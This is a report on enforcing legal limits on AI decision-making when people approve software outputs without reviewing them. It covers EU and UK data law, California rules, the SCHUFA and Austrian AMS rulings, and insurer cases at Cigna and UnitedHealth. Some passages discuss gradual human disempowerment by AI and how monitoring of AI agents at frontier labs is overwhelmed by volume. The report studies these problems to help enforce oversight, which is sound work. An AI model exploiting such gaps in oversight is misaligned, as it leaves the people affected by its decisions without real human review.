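# Enforcing limits on AI decision-making when people sign off without reviewing

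## What a limit on AI decision-making is and how a signature can defeat it

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, which insurance claims to pay, whom to lend to and which online posts to remove. Often the software produces a recommendation, such as a score, a flag or a proposed decision, and a member of staff, the reviewer, approves it before it takes effect. Some laws set a delegation cap, a limit on which decisions, or what share of them, an organisation may leave to AI.

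The easiest way around a limit on AI decision-making is to have a person sign the software's output unchanged. Such limits are hard to enforce mostly because a signature looks the same in the file whether the signer studied the case for half an hour or never opened it.

### Why anyone would limit AI decision-making

One set of reasons for limiting AI decision-making concerns the people affected by the decisions. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that no algorithm, however capable, can legitimately take government decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgment in context. The argument rests on legitimacy and would hold even if the software made fewer mistakes than officials do. A person has to take part in making the decision and answer for it afterwards.

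*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, and that people keep them that way in two ways. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them unintentionally, because none of these systems can run without human work. A government that lives on taxes has a reason to keep its taxpayers productive. An official who applies a rule can use discretion, and a soldier can refuse an order. The unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

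AI could erode this influence through steps that each look sensible. A firm lets software choose its suppliers because the software is quicker and cheaper. Its competitors follow, and a firm that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to them. Agencies adopt the same tools for speed and consistency. With each step, fewer decisions pass through a person who could object, and the institution depends less on people, so it has less reason to serve them. Losses in one area then spread to others, because companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying for more of it. All of this can happen without any AI system malfunctioning or seeking power. On this account, humanity eventually becomes unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

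The early steps of that argument are easier to accept than the last one, which is an extrapolation. Kulveit and colleagues support the last step partly by analogy with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. A reader who doubts that step can still want officials to keep the practical ability to say no. However, *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that AI advice can widen access to expertise and improve decisions that people were making badly, so delegation should always be judged by what it replaces and for whom.

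The competitive pressure, at least, is already visible in the companies that build the most advanced AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, collects what those companies disclose about the AI agents they use in their own research. Anthropic describes its agents' sessions as around 80% idle, waiting for human input. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Senior staff still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. The companies disclose these figures voluntarily and use their own measures, and the figures concern software development, not decisions about citizens. Still, they show how human input can become the slowest part of an automated process. Pistillo and colleagues argue that reviewers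 who face such volumes must either rubber-stamp the work or pass the review to more AI.

Kulveit and colleagues list several limits on AI autonomy that might slow the erosion. Regulators could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in specific domains, and bar AI systems from owning certain assets or taking part in certain markets. Taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms in favour of human agency would support these rules. Kulveit and colleagues do not expect the rules to hold for long. Each rule gives up some of the value AI could have produced, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it, so companies may delegate "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Countries that do not adopt the limits may also outgrow those that do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps until there are sturdier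 solutions, and they concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for those. How long the stopgaps last depends on whether anybody can enforce them.

### Bans on certain decisions and caps on the share

A legislature can write a delegation cap that forbids organisations to leave certain kinds of decision to AI, or one that limits the percentage of decisions AI may make.

The main European example is a ban by kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, counts as automated processing. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*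 sets out the three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if:

- it needs the decision in order to enter into or perform a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

The article is worded as a right but works as a ban with exceptions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that organisations may use such processing only under one of the three exceptions. Even then, they must have safeguards, which may include a right to obtain human intervention.

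The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of those changes from an early compromise draft among the member states. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the package, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament has its own position, and for now the existing article applies.

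The United Kingdom has gone further and narrowed its ban. Its own text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the UK GDPR, now has Articles 22A to 22D where Article 22 used to stand. Article 22A only defines terms. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The ban itself is in Article 22B and covers two situations:

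- The decision uses special-category data, meaning sensitive facts such as health, ethnicity or religion. Organisations may still automate it with the person's explicit consent. They may also do so where a contract makes it necessary or the law requires or authorises it, provided that a substantial public interest justifies using the data.
- The organisation relies on Article 6(1)(ea), a legal ground for processing data in pursuit of what the statute calls a recognised legitimate interest.

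An organisation may automate any other significant decision if it meets the conditions in Article 22C. It must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin describes this as a move to permission with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026.

A signature therefore has different legal effects in the EU and the UK. In the EU, it can take a decision outside a ban. In the UK, automation is lawful anyway for most decisions, but a signature can remove the duty to inform and hear the person. This is because the rules apply only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* by the ICO, the British regulator.

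Canada also limits delegation by kind of decision. The Treasury Board's directive on automated decision-making binds federal institutions and sorts systems by their likely impact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that a human must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels.

A numerical cap would instead limit a measure such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that societies track this fraction, but they do not propose a number. A search of the research literature found no jurisdiction that has enacted a numerical cap, though national statutes or sector rules may contain one. The evidence on enforcement therefore comes from bans on AI making certain kinds of decisions and from other rules that require a person to decide.

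Most of that evidence applies to both bans and caps, because both depend on whether a person formed a judgment on the case. A signature without review makes a forbidden decision look permitted under a ban, and gets an AI decision counted as a human one under a cap. Enforcing a cap also requires somebody to establish the true total for a whole year, whereas enforcers of bans have only had to show that certain decisions broke the rule. An organisation could also meet a cap by giving people the trivial cases and leaving the hard ones to AI.

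### Genuine review and nominal sign-off

In a genuine review, a person examines the case and has the authority, competence, information and time to decide otherwise. A nominal sign-off is formal approval by someone who did not, or could not, examine the case. An AI-made decision is one on which no person formed a judgment, so a decision with only a nominal sign-off is still AI-made, no matter who signed it.

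Each element of genuine review can fail by itself. A clerk may have plenty of time and the full file but no power to depart from the recommendation. A qualified doctor may have that power but see only a one-line summary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of failure modes in AI control, gives nearly the same list and requires a practical ability to refuse, not just a formal right. A reviewer whose manager questions every refusal has that right but may be unable to use it.

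Economists distinguish formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. Park (2026) applies this distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set*, arguing that when a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them, it can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

Neither definition depends on the outcome. A reviewer who studies a hundred cases and agrees with the software every time has still genuinely reviewed them, and a nominal sign-off may approve a correct decision. Agreement alone doesn't show whether genuine review took place, so an enforcer needs evidence of what the reviewer did.

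European guidelines treat a decision as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful and more than a token gesture, notes LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's local authorities. Signing off without reviewing should therefore not change a decision's legal status, but it is hard to prove whether the involvement was meaningful. The next section covers the detailed tests. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) observes that GDPR protection ends once a human is involved, which probably leaves most AI systems outside it, and that the public may learn very little about what the humans in those systems do. It cites the researcher Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies give agencies a loophole to adopt flawed algorithms and escape responsibility for the harm.

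### Why signing is cheaper than reviewing

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case completes six an hour, while one who spends ten seconds completes 360 for the same wage. If the file records only a name, a date and an approval, both reviews look equally compliant, but the faster one costs the organisation a sixtieth as much. Meanwhile, the harm from a wrong decision falls largely on the person it concerns. The bulk denials at the American health insurer Cigna, described in a later section, followed this pattern.

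Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe the general problem in software companies where AI agents write code and people approve it. They use *G* for the rate at which decisions arrive for approval and *H* for the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. The reviewer's time, attention and access to the underlying material limit *H*. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand each decision. As *G* rises above *H*, the reviewer has less time for each one. Once *G* exceeds some multiple of *H* (*G* > τ*H*), the reviewer can no longer reconstruct why a decision is right and starts relying on substitutes, such as a message that the automated tests have passed. They call this ritual review, and note that the system logs the same approval whether or not the reviewer understood the decision.

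Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual. They do not measure τ, and they assume that review collapses at a threshold rather than decaying gradually. The asymmetry behind their argument is harder to dispute. An organisation can raise *G* by buying computing power, whereas *H* grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers, so keeping the two in step means hiring people or slowing down.

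More automated checks may not help, because reviewers under time pressure look at the results of the checks and spend less time on the case itself. Nominal sign-off can also arise without any plan to deceive, even where every employee follows the prescribed procedure, because the volume of cases grew without an increase in staff. A regulator who looks only for bad faith will therefore miss much of it.

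### An example agency and the enforcer's tasks

A hypothetical agency makes 600,000 decisions a year. The law caps AI-made decisions at 50%, so people must make at least 300,000. The agency has 25 reviewers, each with 1,600 working hours a year.

To find out whether people really make those 300,000 decisions, an enforcer first has to classify them, by settling which decisions count as AI-made and what a person must do to change that. The enforcer then has to make the agency record what the software recommended and what the reviewer saw and did. With those records, the enforcer can check the agency's own reports, including whether its reviewers had enough hours for the work it claims. Records can look right even when nobody really reviewed the case, so the enforcer also has to test whether review changes outcomes, for instance by planting cases with known errors. Where doubts remain, inspectors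 examine the agency from the inside, with legal access to its files, systems and staff. Finally, the enforcer has to set penalties high enough that signing without reviewing costs the agency more than it saves.

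## Deciding which decisions count as made by AI

The example agency must show that people made at least 300,000 of its 600,000 decisions. Nobody can check this until the law defines when a decision counts as made by a person. Without that definition, the agency can choose whichever interpretation suits it, and the same files can put it within the cap or far over it.

### Three counting rules

Under a signature rule, a decision counts as human if a named person approved it. An enforcer can apply this rule to an entire database in an afternoon and will catch every decision issued without human involvement. However, the rule misses every decision that a person approved without reviewing, so it encourages this kind of sign-off.

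A capacity rule goes further, requiring that the person who approved the decision had the authority, competence, information and time to decide otherwise. Inspectors can check much of this from job descriptions, staffing figures and the screen that reviewers use, before they look at any individual case. These checks will identify clerks who have no power to refuse, but will miss reviewers who had the power, information and time to decide otherwise and still approved without reviewing the case.

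Under an influence rule, a decision counts as human only if the person's judgment affected the outcome. The better reading of this rule requires that the reviewer formed a view of the case and that a different view would have changed the decision. A reviewer who studies a case and agrees with the software then counts as having decided it. Under a stricter reading, only overrides would count. An agency with accurate software would then appear to have almost no human decisions, and its reviewers would have a reason to reject sound recommendations to fill a quota. An enforcer can estimate influence across many cases but can rarely prove it in one, because no file records what would have happened if the reviewer had taken a different view.

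Suppose the agency reports that people signed 300,000 of its 600,000 decisions. Under the signature rule, AI made the other 300,000, which is exactly 50%, so the agency complies. Now suppose that 60,000 of the signatures came from a team whose members could not reject a recommendation. The capacity rule counts those cases as made by AI, which raises the AI share to 60%. If reviewers on other teams never opened the file in another 90,000 cases, the influence rule leaves 150,000 human decisions and an AI share of 75%.

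The influence rule comes closest to the purpose of a cap. If that purpose is to keep people practically able to say no, a person who never looked at the case does nothing to serve it. But influence is too hard to prove for the rule to work alone. A workable law would probably use the capacity rule first, to reject the sign-offs of whole teams that could not have reviewed anything, and then apply the influence rule to the rest. It would also need a default for doubtful cases. If every decision counted as AI-made unless the organisation produced evidence of review, organisations would no longer benefit from keeping poor records.

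### One loan application under all three rules

An applicant asks a bank for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency supplies a score of 41 out of 100, and the bank's software recommends refusal for any score below 50. The applicant receives a refusal. The table shows how each rule would classify the refusal, depending on what happened inside the bank.

| What happened at the bank | Signature rule | Capacity rule | Influence rule |
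|---|---|---|---|
| The software sent the refusal and no employee saw it | AI-made | AI-made | AI-made |
| A loan officer signed after seeing only the score and the recommendation | Human | AI-made | AI-made |
| The officer had the full file, enough time and the power to lend, but signed without opening the file | Human | Human | AI-made |
| The officer read the file, found that the low score came from a debt since repaid, and refused because the applicant's income was too small | Human | Human | Human |

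The applicant gets the same letter in all four cases. In the fourth, the officer rejected the software's reason but reached the same result for a different reason.

Even that case is not clear-cut, because the officer saw a score of 41 before reading anything else and might have found the income sufficient if the score had been 75. The influence rule counts the refusal as human because she formed a view, even though the software helped her form it.

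### The European tests

European data protection law already combines the capacity and influence rules. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their joint guidelines that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Their example is an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result. They also expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

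In March 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority consulted on a draft of practical guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The final version followed in July and consists of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, according to *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) on the Dutch government site Digital Government. In the draft, the questions about people cover the reviewer's competence and room for discretion, and those about technology and design cover what the screen shows and in what order. The process questions cover timing, workload, authority and support, and the governance questions cover training, testing and monitoring.

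The draft is most useful where it explains that a reviewer may need facts the software never had. An algorithm might flag a payment as possible fraud because someone misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person lives at a protected address. Software might also mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, when a reviewer would notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that if reviewers have no room to decide whether such facts matter, the decision could still count as solely automated.

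Managers can also undermine review through the instructions they give. In one of the draft's examples, an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to decide for the policyholder too often. Those reviewers might have the full file and plenty of time but still not be free to pay a claim. An enforcer who checked only the screen and the staffing figures would miss the instruction.

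The Dutch authority describes its draft as a tool and expressly not as a checklist, since not every question fits every process. That approach suits an organisation designing a review procedure better than it suits an enforcer applying a cap. The enforcer has to count each decision as made either by AI or by a person, and a list of considerations without weights doesn't settle how to count one that got a half-adequate review.

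The British draft comes closer to a test that an enforcer could apply case by case. In guidance updated on 31 March 2026, the ICO lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. A person should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
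- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should apply these criteria to every decision, and the organisation should record how the person took part. Occasional spot-checks are therefore not enough. If the example agency's reviewers examined one in twenty of its 600,000 decisions, 30,000 would count as made by a human and the other 570,000 would not, however careful the checks were.

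The person also has to act before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system decides credit limits in real time, with a person looking at the case only if the customer objects. That decision lacks meaningful human involvement, so offering an appeal afterwards doesn't make an automated decision a human one. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either.

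One of the regulator's own examples is less demanding. A clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and the ICO accepts the resulting warning as a human decision because an HR manager issued it after reviewing the data. The ICO doesn't specify what the review involved, so a manager who spent five seconds confirming that the flag was there could claim to have reviewed the data.

The British text is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq expected the final version that summer in *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The schedule in the ICO's *Technology* has since listed it for winter 2026, and Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described it as forthcoming. A separate statutory code on AI and automated decisions should carry more weight, because courts will have to take it into account, but Mondaq does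 not expect it to take effect before 2027. The Information Commission is now finishing this work, having taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

Clearer guidance would help, since the ICO (2026) refers in its draft impact assessment to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Years earlier, the regulator had suggested a useful default that leaves organisations to prove that their reviews are genuine. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019), it wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may in effect be solely automated.

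In the EU, the pending reform of Article 22 would do little to settle which decisions count as made by AI. The existing article and the European Commission's version both concern decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, so enforcers will have to interpret that word whichever text survives. The Commission proposed to recast the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and to let them rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. In its position paper, EDRi (2026) described this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' early compromise draft apparently dropped the change. The AI half of the package moved ahead separately and reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026).

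### California's two laws

California has two overlapping sets of rules. Under one, the California Privacy Protection Agency regulates technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. A business substantially replaces a human decision when it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses already using such technology for these decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

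This test requires the reviewer to do some analysis as well as have the power to refuse, so the loan officer who never opened the file would fail it. But the agency narrowed its rules before adopting them. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The final rules don't apply if a competent employee really analyses the case, even if she gives the software's output far more weight than anything else.

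SB 947, a newer law on discipline and dismissal at work, handles heavy reliance differently. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under its text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

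The intermediate category is useful because reliance on software comes in degrees, which a simple division between human and automated decisions hides. A cap could include a similar category, so that heavily assisted decisions are reported separately. But the legislature did not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects litigation over its meaning. Employers initially decide for themselves whether they relied primarily on the system, and those that deny doing so avoid both the corroboration and notice requirements.

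Corroboration may also fall short of a fresh judgment, because the reviewer may check the output against the data that produced it rather than against personnel files, interviews or peer reviews. In the Dutch warehouse worker's case, a reviewer who checks the late-arrival flag against the attendance log will find that they match, but will not learn about the worker's visit to the dentist.

SB 947 is stronger on proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A cap needs this kind of default, but the bill's wording is inconsistent. The clause on proof refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties concern disciplinary and termination decisions. The bill's successive versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), show that legislators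 removed deactivation from other provisions, so the word is probably a leftover. A court may still have to decide whether the burden of proof shifts in an ordinary dismissal.

### When a score is already the decision

All these tests concern the person at the end of the process. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an earlier step, the calculation of a credit score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her data. The company gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

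The court rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all loan applications from consumers with low scores. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The credit agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

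The judgment lets an enforcer classify a decision without proving what the loan officer was thinking. An officer who sees only the score of 41 draws strongly on it, so the credit agency made an automated decision regardless of what the officer signed. If she instead sets the score aside and refuses the loan because of the applicant's income, the score no longer counts as an automated decision. The legal status of the agency's work therefore depends on how lenders use its scores, which the agency may not know.

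The court set no threshold for "strongly", and a high refusal rate alone cannot show whether a bank is following the score. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low-scoring applicants may be following the score, or it may be reading every file and finding that most of these applicants are poor risks. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off would be more informative, because their finances should be similar. If the bank refused 30% of applicants who scored 50 or 51 and 95% of those who scored 48 or 49, the score would explain most of the difference.

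The same reasoning arose in litigation over a system developed by the Austrian employment service, AMS. The system estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as age, gender, education and employment history, and sorted them into groups with high, medium and low prospects. The group affected what support they would get. Caseworkers kept the final say, but the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, partly because it feared that caseworkers would adopt the results routinely.

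A federal court lifted the prohibition that December. It accepted that the caseworkers made the decisions, and it found that the mere possibility of their routinely adopting the calculated value was not enough to show otherwise. Three years later, shortly after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the federal court's ruling. The caseworkers' formal right to make the final decision could no longer settle the case. The outcome now depended on how far the calculated value determined their decisions, which the lower court had not established.

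The two Austrian rulings correspond to different rules for deciding which decisions count as made by AI. The federal court relied largely on caseworkers' ability to depart from the score, while the Supreme Administrative Court looked at the score's influence on their decisions. The dispute also shows how hard that influence is to assess in advance. The authority acted before the planned national rollout, so nobody could yet compare the scores with caseworkers' decisions across the country.

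### Three ways of relabelling a decision

If the rule for counting AI-made decisions depends on how an organisation describes its software, the organisation can lower its count by changing the description, without forging any signatures.

The simplest way to avoid limits on AI decisions is to call the output decision support. The Austrian system's official name described it as an assistance system, and suppliers of similar tools have an incentive to do the same. Large sums can depend on the classification. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. An enforcer can instead examine how much weight the output carries in practice. New York City's hiring law partly does this by covering tools whose output employers weight above every other criterion.

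A second method moves the decision into an earlier score. The bank in the loan example could argue that its software merely applies a rule that managers wrote, which is to refuse any score below 50. The ICO's position gives this argument some support, because it does not treat the mechanical application of a human rule as a decision by the system. Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. But recognising a type of card requires no assessment of the customer, whereas the bank's software assessed the applicant to produce the score of 41. The ICO treats a lettings platform that evaluates people's rental history and behaviour, then automatically accepts or rejects them, as making decisions about them.

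SCHUFA closes much of this route under the GDPR, but a cap on AI decisions would need a further provision. If the credit agency makes the decision, that decision might count towards the agency's total instead of the bank's. Banks could then meet their caps by buying scores from outside. To prevent this, the law could require an organisation to count every decision in which it draws strongly on a score, no matter who calculated the score.

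AI decision-making is hardest to detect when a person has a real choice among options that AI selected. Park's distinction between formal and real authority applies here. A manager who chooses freely among three proposals satisfies the signature rule, and may also satisfy the capacity and influence rules, since her choice determines which proposal goes ahead. But if a better option never reached her, applying these rules would not reveal that it was missing.

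In recruitment, the share of decisions made by AI depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, software shortlists ten, and a manager interviews all ten and hires one. The company can describe this as a single hiring decision made by a person. But nobody assessed the 490 applicants the software rejected, so if each applicant counts as a separate decision, AI made 98% of them. Such cases are unlikely to be rare, since the British regulator found that many employers using automated recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

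Counting by affected person works for shortlists because each rejected applicant has a name and a file. It works less well where software drafts policies, budgets or treatment plans, because the discarded options may not be recorded. For those decisions, an enforcer would need to know which alternatives the software considered and whether the reviewer could ask for others.

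## How nominal review worked in benefits and health insurance

In the best-documented cases of nominal sign-off, a doctor or an official formally made each decision. Outsiders could tell almost nothing about the review from the decision letters. They learned how little review took place mainly from internal management records, such as counts of cases per doctor and performance targets.

### Cigna's batch denials

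Many American states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A nurse used to screen the claim before a doctor known as a medical director reviewed it, and the process could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna often found it cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test than to question the claim.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had found a way to keep the doctor's signature and drop most of the cost. Its system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), was by then more than a decade old. According to company documents and former employees, it worked as follows:

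1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would accept each one.
2. After treating a patient, a doctor or laboratory billed Cigna, giving one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
3. Software compared the codes with the list and flagged the claim if they did not match.
4. The flagged claims went in batches to a medical director, who saw no patient records.
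5. The medical director rejected the whole batch with an electronic signature, and each patient received a letter saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director alone rejected 121,000. At 1.2 seconds each, the example agency's staff could sign all 300,000 of its supposedly human decisions in 100 of the 40,000 hours its reviewers work each year.

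A monthly spreadsheet exposed the practice. Cigna sent it to its medical directors, showing how many PxDx cases each of them had cleared. The company kept it to track output, but the counts were too high for anyone to have read the files. An enforcer who had asked only for the decision letters would have received hundreds of thousands of apparent medical judgments, each with a doctor's name on it.

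Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden, a physician, became suspicious because the denial letter was so vague. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

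Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that estimate was right, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand without anyone having examined them. The savings came from denying many small claims. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after calculating in 2014 that doing so would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim.

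### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement on its website, Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the company automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. Doctors can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology without algorithms or AI, and says medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match.

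Most of this could be true even if ProPublica's figures are correct. An enforcer can learn nothing from the 94% figure about the remaining 6%, which are the claims that a doctor had to review. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers on the scorecard. Cigna also compares PxDx with the way Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, handles wrongly coded bills. ProPublica points out that Medicare's automatic system does not refuse payment on medical grounds, and those are the refusals that require a doctor.

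A delegation cap that covered only AI might not apply to PxDx. An organisation could avoid such a cap by using a lookup table, even though the doctor would contribute as little to the decision as with AI.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. The plan documents said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled PxDx. Drozd rejected the interpretation that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge was ruling on the patients' allegations, before any trial. He also dismissed their claims for the denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, according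 to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

Three of the plaintiffs lost standing to challenge PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that the company had not used it on their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients cannot tell from a denial letter which process the insurer used, so the insurer's own records determine who can sue over nominal sign-off.

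Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties have asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026. The existing schedule sets the trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

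### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Staff at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, spent far longer than a second on each patient, but former employees complained that managers left them little freedom to disagree with the software.

The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, a taxpayer-funded alternative to Medicare that private insurers run. When a member leaves hospital for a nursing home, the insurer decides how long to pay for the stay. UnitedHealth gave this work to NaviHealth, a company it bought in 2020, which used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need to stay. In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reconstructed the process from internal documents and interviews with former employees.

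A case manager, often a therapist by training, entered the patient's diagnosis and answered questions such as how much trouble the patient had eating with a spoon. The program compared the answers with a database of six million earlier patients and predicted a discharge date. The case manager gathered the medical records and either argued for more days of care or recommended ending payment. One of NaviHealth's doctors then made the final decision.

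In 2022, NaviHealth expected case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days the program had predicted. In 2023, it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The company calculated this across all of a case manager's patients, so if the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for about 101. One patient could stay longer if another left early, but each extension used up some of that small margin. Former employees said they could be disciplined or even fired for missing the target, and that most of their requests for more days failed.

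The doctor's review may have been weak too. In 2021, staff complained that one doctor kept overruling their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth told STAT that it did not know of such complaints and that it trains its doctors to read all the documents. If the supervisor was right, the doctor could overrule the case managers, who had studied the patient, without reading all of their work.

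In some cases, the prediction appears in the patient's own records. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a different insurer that also used NaviHealth. In 2019, its program estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. A NaviHealth doctor cited that figure when concluding that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. She could not yet dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her more than three weeks of treatment.

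UnitedHealth denies that it uses the program to refuse care. It says medical directors make these decisions under Medicare's coverage rules and nH Predict only helps staff, patients and families plan. NaviHealth describes the 1% target as one of several performance measures, based on company-wide data. Some of STAT's evidence fits this account. The case managers described in one internal presentation met the target early in 2023 but went over it in the summer, so staff did not always hold patients to the predicted dates.

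Even so, NaviHealth's target for its case managers is strong evidence of pressure, and an enforcer could find it without opening any medical files. Their annual goals included matching patients' stays to the program's predictions, so a job description granting them full clinical discretion would have been misleading.

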